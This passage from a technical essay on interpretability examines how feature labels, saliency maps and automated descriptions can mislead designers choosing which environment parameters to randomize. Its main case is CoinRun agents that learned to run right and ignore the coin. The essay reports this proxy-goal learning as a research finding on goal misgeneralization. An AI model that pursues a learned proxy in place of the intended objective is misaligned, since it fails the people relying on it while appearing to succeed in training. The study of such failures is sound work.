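The researchers also factorized the activations themselves, which groups channels by what they respond to. Factorizing attributions accounts for this and for whether the response changes the value. The researchers found that it usually picks out more important features when they allow only a few directions. Most of the directions were close to single channels.

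One of these features was for coins. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, as one would expect if the agent had learned to collect coins and stay alive. A mistake by the network also supported the label. Its estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step, and the researchers traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, that the network had mistaken for a coin.

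The researchers also edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, and the agent then died more often from exactly those hazards. They made no such edit for coins. The evidence for the coin feature was therefore that it responded to coins and raised the critic's estimate, in levels where the coin was always at the end. No one had yet tested whether the agent's behaviour depended on the feature.

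### One total, many ways to divide it

Some attributions had an unexpected sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the position next to it. The researchers' best guess was collinearity, meaning that two things occur together so regularly that their contributions can't be separated using the data. Their example was coins and long walls, which both mark the end of every level.

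Let $c$ be 1 when a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ do the same for a long wall. A simplified critic computes

$$V = V_0 + \beta_c\, c + \beta_w\, w$$

Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. In training, $c$ and $w$ are always equal, so the weights only need to satisfy $\beta_c + \beta_w = 2$. The researchers gave two solutions, one with $\beta_c = 1$ and $\beta_w = 1$, and the other with $\beta_c = 3$ and $\beta_w = -1$. Setting $\beta_c = 0$ and $\beta_w = 2$ fits the training levels just as well and describes a critic that ignores the coin.

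Attribution can show how a particular network divides the credit, but the training levels do not favour one division over another, so a second network with the same training score might divide it differently. A real network could also respond in ways that the simplified critic cannot, such as responding to a coin only when there is a wall beside it, and the yellow-brown shape is compatible with that too. Only levels in which $c$ and $w$ differ would narrow the possibilities.

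### Running past the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the cheese maze paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents avoided enemies and obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

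In a forum post about the experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues report that the published 2020 agent behaved the same way in the modified game as their new agents did. When it didn't run into the coin by accident, it went to the end of the level. This suggests that the failure was not specific to the new agents.

An agent that ignores the coin can still often collect it by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent while testing a remedy of their own, and ran it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. This rate does not show that the agent was partly seeking coins, because a policy that only moved right, choosing at random among running, jumping and pressing down, collected the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-percentage-point difference probably comes from the trained agent's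 skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also found the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. It stayed there because reaching the wall does not end the level.

Shah and colleagues investigated the same question by making the coin invisible. Their agent, trained on ordinary levels, earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, at each position they tested. An agent that was looking for the coin should have done worse when it couldn't see it.

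Koch and colleagues then examined the network's internals again, using the tools from 2020. On levels with the coin moved, the coin generally no longer had positive value attribution. They also recomputed the features from those levels. Ordinary levels had given one clear coin feature, but these levels gave several features whose strongest examples mixed coins with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. None picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. Koch and colleagues called these results "somewhat inconclusive" because the network seemed sensitive to coins in some way, but they could not tell how.

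One of the 2020 researchers replied to the post with two cautions about the comparison. First, the published network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the slightly different version in Procgen, so the coin's position was not the only change. Second, Koch and colleagues had used the modified levels both to choose the features and to compute the attributions. The old coin direction may still have been there with some attribution, but too little for the factorization to select it. This could be tested by keeping the directions from ordinary levels and using the modified levels only to compute attributions. If the attribution fell, the coin direction might be less active away from the wall, or equally active but with less influence on the value. The researcher guessed that the cause was a mixture of both.

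The difference matters when choosing an environment parameter. If the direction is less active, "coin" was the wrong name, and the feature represented something more like "coin at the end of a level". If it is equally active but has less influence, the name was right, but the credit assigned to the coin depended on its surroundings. The recorded examples from ordinary levels would have looked the same in either case.

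### Separating the coin, the wall and the direction

The feature analysis hadn't settled what the agent was pursuing, so the team turned to tests that changed the environment. In the forum post, they had followed the critic's estimate through a single test level. The estimate plausibly reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

For the 2022 version of the paper, Koch and colleagues recorded the critic's estimate for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, including the end, where it had always been in training. In the simplified critic, this means $\beta_c$ was close to zero and nearly all the credit belonged to the end of the level. A critic that needed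 to see a coin beside a wall would have given a lower estimate at the end of a level when the coin was missing. The images came from the team's own agents, though, so the result doesn't show how the 2020 network had divided the credit.

Attribution alone had not established this. The team also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate by taking its gradient with respect to the image. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. But the maps sometimes also highlighted coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and the signs of the effects were so hard to interpret that the team looked only at their size. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. The image comparison gave a direct answer because it varied the coin and the stage of the level separately.

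The team then tested the policy. An agent that runs past a coin to the end of a level might be heading for the wall or simply moving right, and these looked the same in earlier levels because the wall always stopped it. The team therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. If the policy had been directed at the same position, the agent would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the permeable wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

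The table sets out what each of the three goals would lead an agent to do.

| Goal | Ordinary level | Coin moved to another place | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Runs to the right end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the right end | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Runs to the right end | Runs past the coin to the wall | Continues through the wall |
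| *What the agents did* | *Ran to the right end* | *Generally ran past the coin to the wall* | *Continued through the wall, 114 times out of 114* |

The critic had thus learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Koch and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The actor and critic could learn different goals because every training level ended at the wall, so moving right and going to the wall always had the same result.

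The 2020 features came from attributions of the value function, so they describe what the critic responds to, and the critic doesn't choose the actions. Integrated gradients works equally well on the policy's outputs, so a search for proxies in a pilot agent should include them. Even then, it could miss a goal like "move right", because it only divides up the difference between an output and $F(0)$, the output when the layer's activations are all zero. If a policy favours the rightward actions almost regardless of what is in view, much of that preference could already be present in $F(0)$, where no feature would get credit for it. Nobody has checked whether this happens in CoinRun, but the formula implies that a constant preference doesn't show up in the attributions.

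### Moving the coin during training

Randomizing the coin's position in a small share of levels removed most of the problem. Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested them all with the coin always placed at random. They counted how often an agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level. Judging by their graph, randomizing the coin in 2% of levels cut this failure to about a third of its original rate, and it declined further as the share rose. But the agents trained with randomization died or got stuck more often than those trained without it. They may not have fully learned to reach a coin wherever it lies, which takes more skill than running right.

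The 2% figure is of the same order of magnitude as the share that was enough in Cheese on a Dish. For an agent trained on 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels with the coin out of place.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and a pool of nearly 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as Koch and colleagues used. With the coin always at the end of the level, their agents still learned the proxy of going to the end.

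Then they varied the range of the coin's position instead of the share of unusual levels. They rewrote the generator to let a user set the coin's maximum distance from the end, as a percentage of the level's length. The coin then dropped until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere in it. These results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

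The two repairs separated the coin from the end of the level in different ways. Koch and colleagues moved the coin in few levels, but it could land anywhere. Shah and colleagues placed it in steps of 10% of the level, so a range of 20% allowed three positions, including the very end. About two thirds of their training levels therefore separated the coin from the end, though never by more than a fifth of the level. Either a few large separations or many small ones can evidently be enough to repair the agent in this game.

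Neither result is sure to hold in other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried something similar in their maze, where the cheese is usually in the corner. They included some training levels with the cheese somewhere in a square region next to that corner, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere. With ordinary domain randomization, the agents scored poorly whatever the size of the region. One difference is that Shah and colleagues drew every CoinRun training level from the widened range, while most of the maze training levels still had the cheese in the corner. A designer who has found the right parameter still has to test how widely and how often to vary it.

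### From the label to a parameter

Someone choosing what to randomize from the 2020 feature list alone would probably have chosen nothing. The label "coin" matches what the designers wanted the agent to pursue, the feature's attribution was positive, and the agent finished about 199 of every 200 levels. A designer looking for proxies would move on to features with more suspicious labels.

A more cautious designer might randomize the coins' colour, size or artwork, worried that the agent recognizes coins too narrowly. This is the same mistake as varying the dish's colour in the cheese maze, but it is harder to notice here because the feature doesn't represent the proxy at all.

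The researchers found 16 directions by factorizing activations, and the one they labeled "Long left-facing wall" was the critic's proxy. A designer who suspected this proxy might have varied the height or texture of the walls, or removed the wall at the end of some levels. Those changes would have disrupted the critic, but an agent that moves right would still have earned full reward. None of the labels corresponds to moving right.

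The coin's position is the parameter that separates all three goals, but the label "coin" would lead someone to that parameter only if they already suspected that position was the problem. The label correctly identifies the kind of object the feature responds to in training, but it omits the object's location and the possibility that the policy doesn't depend on the object.

The recorded examples contained a clue to the coin's position. The agent is always in the middle of the frame, and when the researchers sorted the coin feature's strongest examples by position on the screen, the left half was mostly empty, because the coin was always level with the agent or to its right. Someone who asked where the examples lay, as well as what they had in common, could have noticed that the agent never had to turn back for a coin, then confirmed in the generator's code that the coin is always at the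 end.

Koch and colleagues already knew the game, and, like Shah and colleagues, they had to change its code to vary the coin's position.

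## Labels written by people, and how they go wrong

The label "coin" correctly described what the CoinRun feature responded to in training, but it was still misleading about which parameter to randomize. Other labels describe the feature incorrectly, usually because of the examples the person happened to look at.

To label a feature, a researcher sorts the recorded frames by the feature's strength and writes a phrase for what the top-ranked image patches have in common. The 2020 CoinRun researchers limited how many patches could come from any one part of the screen, to get a more varied set. Even so, they labeled two of their 16 directions "Left end of platform" and two others "Right end of platform". Someone who reads only the labels can't tell apart the two directions that share one.

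People can learn a good deal from such examples. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that activated one unit of an image classifier very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images made by feature visualization, compared with 50% for guessing. People familiar with such networks did no better than others, so hiring experts to write the labels may not help much. But the new images also came from the two ends of the unit's range, where the difference is easiest to see.

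### Extreme examples

One of the 16 CoinRun directions has the label "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all of its top examples contain a buzzsaw. But one of the researchers later pointed out that the feature is often active during play on platforms with no buzzsaw.

For example, suppose the feature's strength is $3p + b$, where $p$ is 1 if there is a platform and $b$ is 1 if there is a buzzsaw. A platform alone gives 3, a buzzsaw alone gives 1, and the two together give 4. Sorting frames by strength puts those with both first, so every top example shows a buzzsaw, although the platform contributes three quarters of the strength. Someone who sees only these examples might shorten the label to "buzzsaw" and randomize the number of buzzsaws, even though the feature mostly follows the placement of platforms.

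The top of the list is also a tiny part of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect on average, and the top 100 for 1.5%. Even the strongest tenth accounted for only 31%. Each of the top 15 images did matter about nine times as much as an average image, so the top examples are not a bad place to start, but a label based on them leaves most of the effect unexplained. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high strength and to dog-like animals at lower strength. (Features in a sparse dictionary are silent on most inputs, so their effect is probably more concentrated.)

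People's understanding of a unit also drops quickly below its strongest activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image models. With photographs as examples, participants picked the strongly activating image about 80% of the time when the test images came from the extremes. For two of the models, the researchers then drew the test images from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance. Activation strengths tapered off smoothly from the peak, with no second cluster, so the researchers had no sign that the weaker images belonged to a separate kind of behaviour. The participants had understood less about the units than their scores on the extreme images suggested.

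The most relevant case for finding proxies is in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), which examines an image model with a known bias. The examples that activated a unit most strongly did not reveal the bias, but examples from the middle of its activation range did. One likely reason is that the strongest examples have everything the unit responds to, while weaker ones may have only the spurious part. In the cheese maze, a frame where the dish is half hidden or far away could be more informative than the clearest picture of cheese on a dish.

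### Position on the screen

A convolutional layer applies the same detectors at every position in the image, but later layers can use the results differently depending on position. One feature can therefore have unrelated functions in different parts of the screen.

The CoinRun coin feature, for example, also responds to the speed display. The original game paints two small squares in the top left corner to show horizontal and vertical speed, because the network has no memory and can't infer motion from a single image. The coin feature responds strongly when the horizontal square is white, which indicates that the agent is running right at full speed.

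A designer who adds up this feature's strength over the whole frame would find it high in many frames without a coin. Given only the label "coin", the designer might conclude that the network detects coins badly and randomize the coins' artwork. The relevant setting for those frames is whether the game draws the speed squares, which the Procgen version of CoinRun leaves out. The overlooked half of the feature also tracks running to the right, which the agent turned out to pursue. Nobody has shown that the feature and this behavior are connected, but a researcher who knew about both halves would have had a reason to check.

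### Look-alikes

Earlier, the CoinRun critic's estimate of success rose for one time step because a curved shape in the background resembled a coin. The same search found a larger mistake. The network mistook the agent, drawn in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and the critic's estimate fell from 94% to 85%. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but the misread agent accounted for most of the drop. Both mistakes were too brief to change the agent's behaviour.

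Labels such as "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle" name objects in the game, but the network probably recognizes those objects by small pixel patterns that other things can also produce. Varying the number or position of buzzsaws would not prevent the network from mistaking something else for one, because those mistakes depend on the agent's colour and the background artwork. An agent that went towards coin-like shapes would need randomized backgrounds, which the label "coin" does not suggest.

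The researchers found both cases by inspecting only the time steps where an action turned out much better or worse than the critic expected. This method finds look-alikes that disturb the critic, but it can miss any that change only the choice of action.

### The wrong level of generality

A person could easily label a feature for left-moving enemies "enemy". The CoinRun researchers chose the narrower label, and the results of removing the feature from the network support their choice. The agent's failures from left-moving enemies rose from 0.16% of levels to 4.69%, while failures from right-moving enemies rose only from 0.12% to 0.97%. Some of the second increase may come from enemies turning round. A designer who had read "enemy" would have randomized the number of enemies but not their direction.

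The label "buzzsaw obstacle" seems too broad in another way. Removing that feature raised the share of levels failed because of buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, but making the buzzsaws invisible raised it to 32.20%, so the network must have other ways to detect them. A designer who assumed this feature was the only one, and tested the agent by removing it, would underestimate how much the agent relies on seeing buzzsaws.

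Top examples cannot settle the level of generality when the general thing and the specific thing always appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give the example of a dog's eye, which nearly always appears with a dog's face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, they tested whether visualizations help people separate such parts. Participants saw two versions of a strongly activating photograph, each with a patch covering a different place, and had to say which version still activated the unit more. Participants with no example images were right 60% of the time, because they could guess that the main object mattered. Those who saw photographs, synthetic images or a mixture as examples were right 66 to 68% of the time. This gain is much smaller than in the first study, although the task is much closer to a designer's problem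 of deciding which part of the scene to change.

Properties of the same object can be just as hard to separate. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe two features of an image model that are active on nearly identical images and regions. They strengthened or weakened each feature, decoded the result into a picture, and found that one controlled whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was. In a level generator these would often be separate settings, such as whether monsters appear and how many, and the top examples would not show which one to vary.

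Looking at a wider range of examples usually helps with this, but not always. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scored labels by how well a reader could use them to identify the texts that activate a feature. A language model wrote the labels, but a person has to make the same choice of examples. For one feature, the label based on the strongest examples was too narrow and scored 0.74, against 0.93 for a label based on the whole range. For a feature about food, the label based on the strongest examples scored 0.89, while randomly sampled examples hid the pattern and led to a label that scored 0.54.

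### Patterns that belong to the dataset

The label a person writes can depend on which collection of inputs the examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this by accident in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, which the researchers treated as neurons. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date, and the sentences from novels that most activated it described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

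To see how common this was, the researchers took the ten strongest sentences for each of 25 neurons, the ten strongest for each of 33 random directions, and 29 sets of ten sentences chosen at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

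The result for random directions is more troubling, because we wouldn't expect a random direction to mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the effect to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the neighbours differ between datasets. Differences between annotators show that they also read some patterns into the sentences themselves.

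Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Between 23 and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend within any one dataset, but only 1.9% did in all four. They therefore advise testing a label on several datasets.

If the sentences had come from a generator with adjustable settings, a designer who inspected neuron 221 on Quora would have varied the song titles, and one who inspected it on Wikipedia would have varied the dates. A game-playing agent's dataset is whatever the level generator produces, and neighbouring frames of play look even more alike than neighbouring sentences. Koch and colleagues saw a similar change when they recomputed the CoinRun features from levels where the coin had been moved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a biased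 dataset can produce misleading explanations even when all the examples are real.

### Labels for a correlate of the cause

A label can also describe the examples well in every available dataset and still name something that only accompanies the cause. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) is the best test of this in game-playing agents. It covers saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much changing it would alter the network's output. People use these maps much as they use top-activating examples, by looking at what lights up and naming it.

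Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned, and only three were backed by any further experiment. Some claims could not be tested at all, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, formed by watching saliency maps during play. Each claim named what the map highlighted, what the agent had supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. They trained agents on two Atari games in Toybox, a reimplementation that lets a user set the state of the game directly. They could therefore move an object and let the game draw a normal picture, whereas a saliency method blurs or masks pixels and may produce an image that the game never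 would.

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** The player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A gap through the bricks, or tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows, and the gap lights up strongly on the maps. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, so that the same tunnel appeared elsewhere. The salience of the tunnel weakened when they moved it left and grew when they moved it right, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's salience depended heavily on its location.

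- **The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the agent walks along passages while avoiding enemies, and the displayed score is often as salient as the agent itself. The game is deterministic, so the agent might use the score as a guide to where it is in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the reward that the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the maps kept much the same pattern. The change in reward and the change in salience were only weakly correlated, at 0.04 to 0.27.

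- **Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to light up more when they came close, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies did show a weak correlation between distance and salience in the expected direction ($r = -0.28$). When the researchers moved the enemies nearer and further away, the correlations for all five were close to zero, between −0.06 and 0.04.

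Each claim suggests a different parameter to randomize. "Aims at tunnels" suggests randomizing whether the wall has a tunnel, although the horizontal position of the bricks had the larger documented effect. "Nearby enemies" suggests randomizing how close the enemies start, but the maps gave no real reason to do that. The score is a more encouraging case because the agent did depend on it and the display is easy to randomize. But the map stayed the same whether the agent coped or died, so a designer couldn't use it to tell what about the score mattered.

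These tests cover only one kind of agent on two games. In Breakout, the researchers measured the saliency map but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at some tunnels. The lower rewards in Amidar could be partly due to scores that never appeared in the network's training. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but don't explain behaviour by themselves.

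Feature labels seem to have the same weakness. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds that automated labels for a language model's features often fail to match both the texts that activate a feature and what happens when researchers steer with it.

### Checks and their cost

Each error has a check that can catch it.

| Error | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits only the strongest examples | Sample examples from the middle of the range and from frames where the feature is silent | More reading for each feature |
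| The feature does another job elsewhere on the screen | Find the strongest example at each screen position | One more pass over the recorded frames |
| Something else resembles the labelled object | Inspect frames where the critic's estimate jumps | A little computation and some inspection by hand |
| The label is too narrow or too broad | Use the label to predict the feature's strength on new frames | Ratings, unless the simulator records the labelled thing |
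| The pattern belongs to the dataset | Repeat the labelling on other levels and on random directions | A second source of levels, and at least twice the labelling |
| The label names a correlate | Change the labelled thing in the game and hold the rest fixed | A simulator that lets users set its state |

The first of these checks is worth the effort. Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and image model, and asked which of two similar images activated the feature more. A text label alone gave 59 to 74% accuracy. The top examples themselves did 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points better, so the labels had lost some information. Adding examples with low activation raised accuracy by a further 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding pictures decoded from an edited feature raised it by only one or two points more on most datasets,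 and slightly lowered it for one image model on the most varied dataset. The judge was a model, not a person. Decoding pictures also needs a network trained for that purpose, which a pilot agent wouldn't normally have, but a simulator can already draw a frame with one thing changed.

Predicting the feature's strength on new frames is a stricter test than the usual one, in which raters see the top examples and judge whether the label fits them. As *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out, the usual test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the labelled thing. The label "object" would pass it for the coin feature. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measure the correlation over all inputs instead:

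$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's strength on input $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the labelled thing is present and 0 if not, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. This measure penalizes the label "object" because most objects don't activate the coin feature.

The difficulty is finding $c_i$. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among online raters. Suppose that a coin is visible in 100 of 10,000 frames. A rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 87 of them, but would also mark about 1,287 frames without a coin. Using three raters for every image would cost about $600 per label. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720, or about $4 per label, by choosing the images most likely to be informative and combining the ratings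 statistically. In a simulator, the game state already records whether a coin is in view, so $c_i$ is free and exact for anything the state tracks. People have to supply labels like "curved yellow-brown shape", which don't correspond to any variable in the game.

Checking labels at $4 each would cost about $64 for the 16 CoinRun directions and about $65,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features, the size that Ahmed and colleagues trained on OpenVLA. These figures exclude the time people spend writing the labels.

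## Automated descriptions of features

Paying people to label a dictionary of thousands of features is expensive, but language models can both write the labels and check them. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that describing 1.5 million features of the language model GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama 3.1 rate, describing a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $14, although features of camera images would probably cost more. A designer can therefore afford a description for every feature, but still has to judge how far to trust it when choosing a parameter.

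### Describe, predict, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard loop, which has three steps. First, a language model reads texts marked with how active a neuron is on each word and writes a short explanation. Next, a model uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each word of a text. Finally, the explanation gets a score for how closely the predictions match the real activity. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2.

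*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), AI Singapore's repost of OpenAI's announcement, reports that the vast majority of these early explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

Researchers have since applied the loop to sparse dictionaries and changed the examples and the test. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a model writes a description from strongly activating texts in which the active words are marked. It then picks, from a set of unmarked texts that includes random ones, those that should activate the feature. The score is the share it gets right. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits descriptions to 20 words. The model sorts documents into bands by how strongly it expects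 them to activate the feature, and the score is the rank correlation between predicted and true bands.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guards against several of the errors that human labellers make. The describing model reads up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's active range. Two models write descriptions and test each other's on articles that neither was given while writing. Some of the test examples are deliberately hard because the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. A description that is too broad will probably fail on these, although it would pass against random text.

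*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) discusses structural shortcuts in the data used to score explanations. These shortcuts could let a scorer do well without using the explanation.

### Inputs that fit the description but leave the feature silent

Every one of these tests picks its examples by the feature's activity. Let $F$ stand for "the feature is active" and $D$ for "the input fits the description". If half the test examples are active and half are silent, and the scorer applies the description perfectly, the expected score is

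$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,P(D \mid F) + P(\text{not } D \mid \text{not } F)\,\right]$$

The formula leaves out $P(F \mid D)$, the share of fitting inputs on which the feature is active.

For example, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 recorded frames show a dish, and that a feature is active on only 100 of those and on nothing else. "Dish" fits every active frame. Of the 9,900 silent frames, 900 show a dish, so the description is wrong on about 9% of them. The score is about 0.95, for a feature that misses nine dishes in ten. With a rarer object the score hides the problem even better. If 100 frames show a dish and the feature is active on ten of them, the score is above 0.99. (The correlation over all frames that Oikarinen and colleagues recommend would be only about 0.3 in both cases.)

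Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such features are in a language model. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of the new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. In a dictionary of about a million features, they found 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

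The generated texts might have been poor imitations of the feature's real examples, so people judged a sample without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

About 6% of well-scored features had poor sensitivity, but the study could only test easier features. Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than 15 activating texts in two million words or word fragments, and features that stopped activating when they shortened the texts. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled. A feature for a cue that appears in few training levels would probably not have passed this filter.

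Tian and colleagues also left written descriptions out of the procedure. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt produced texts that activated the features less often, and they suspect that the descriptions were sometimes too general. A designer who has only the description will therefore probably do worse than these figures suggest.

Absorption is one known cause of missed inputs. Training a dictionary penalizes every active feature, and letting a narrow feature replace a broad one can reduce that penalty. A feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because a feature for algebra is active there. In the cheese maze, a "dish" feature might be inactive on dishes beside a wall because a "dish beside a wall" feature is active instead. A designer who tested the pilot agent by switching off the "dish" feature would then underestimate how much the agent relies on dishes.

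Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. Enlarging a dictionary to catch a rare proxy therefore produces features that fail to activate on more of the inputs their descriptions cover. These measurements come only from language models.

### Descriptions from a blank image

A description can also predict a feature's activity well but be wrong about what the feature does in the network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 neurons in two ways. One test checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation. The other checked whether the neuron carried the concept's influence on the model's output. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and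 the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, start from the causal side. They use models in which a vision network passes its result to a language model. They feed in a blank white image and add one feature's direction to the vision network's activations at every position:

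$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_j$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, which the researchers chose using a separate set of 500 features. They then ask the language model what the image shows. Since the image is empty, anything the answer describes should come from the feature. The method uses no example images, so a biased set of them can't distort its descriptions.

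To compare descriptions, the researchers used a test that, unlike the standard score, starts from the description. An image generator drew pictures from each description, and the score is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more strongly than a random photograph, so 0.5 is chance. For the vision network of Gemma 3, descriptions from the blank image scored 0.675, and descriptions from the five strongest images scored 0.791. Descriptions produced by showing the model those five images while steering with the feature scored highest, at 0.838. The ranking was the same for a second model.

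Steering was less likely to mistake a background feature for an animal feature. Among the 300 features on which the two methods disagreed most about the relevant region of the image, there were 125 for which the description from top images named an animal and the one from steering named a background. One feature was described as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images and as a dense cluster of thin branches with berries from steering. Animals and their surroundings appear together in photographs, as dishes and cheese do in the maze, and a designer looking for proxies would want to know about the background. The count of 125 comes from a version that showed whole images with a heatmap over the active parts. When the researchers hid everything else, the count fell to 23, but the score on the generated pictures also fell, to 0.723.

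A small pilot agent has no language model attached to its vision layers, so this method doesn't work on it directly. The description also gives the feature's meaning in the language model, which may differ from its effect on an action.

### Names from a fixed list

A free-text description of a feature can refer to something that no simulator setting controls. The alternative is to list the possible names first and let a rule assign them to features. Ahmed et al.'s MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis) does this for robot policies. Its list contains state concepts, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decision concepts, such as "the gripper closes next". The simulator records whether each concept is true at every step.

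For a feature and a concept, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of activation vectors on which the feature is active and $\mathcal{X}$ the set on which the concept is true. The rule uses two quantities:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\mathcal{F} \cap \mathcal{X}|}{|\mathcal{F}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\mathcal{F} \cap \mathcal{X}|}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's activity that the concept covers, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the feature. Recall is $P(F \mid D)$, which the standard score omits.

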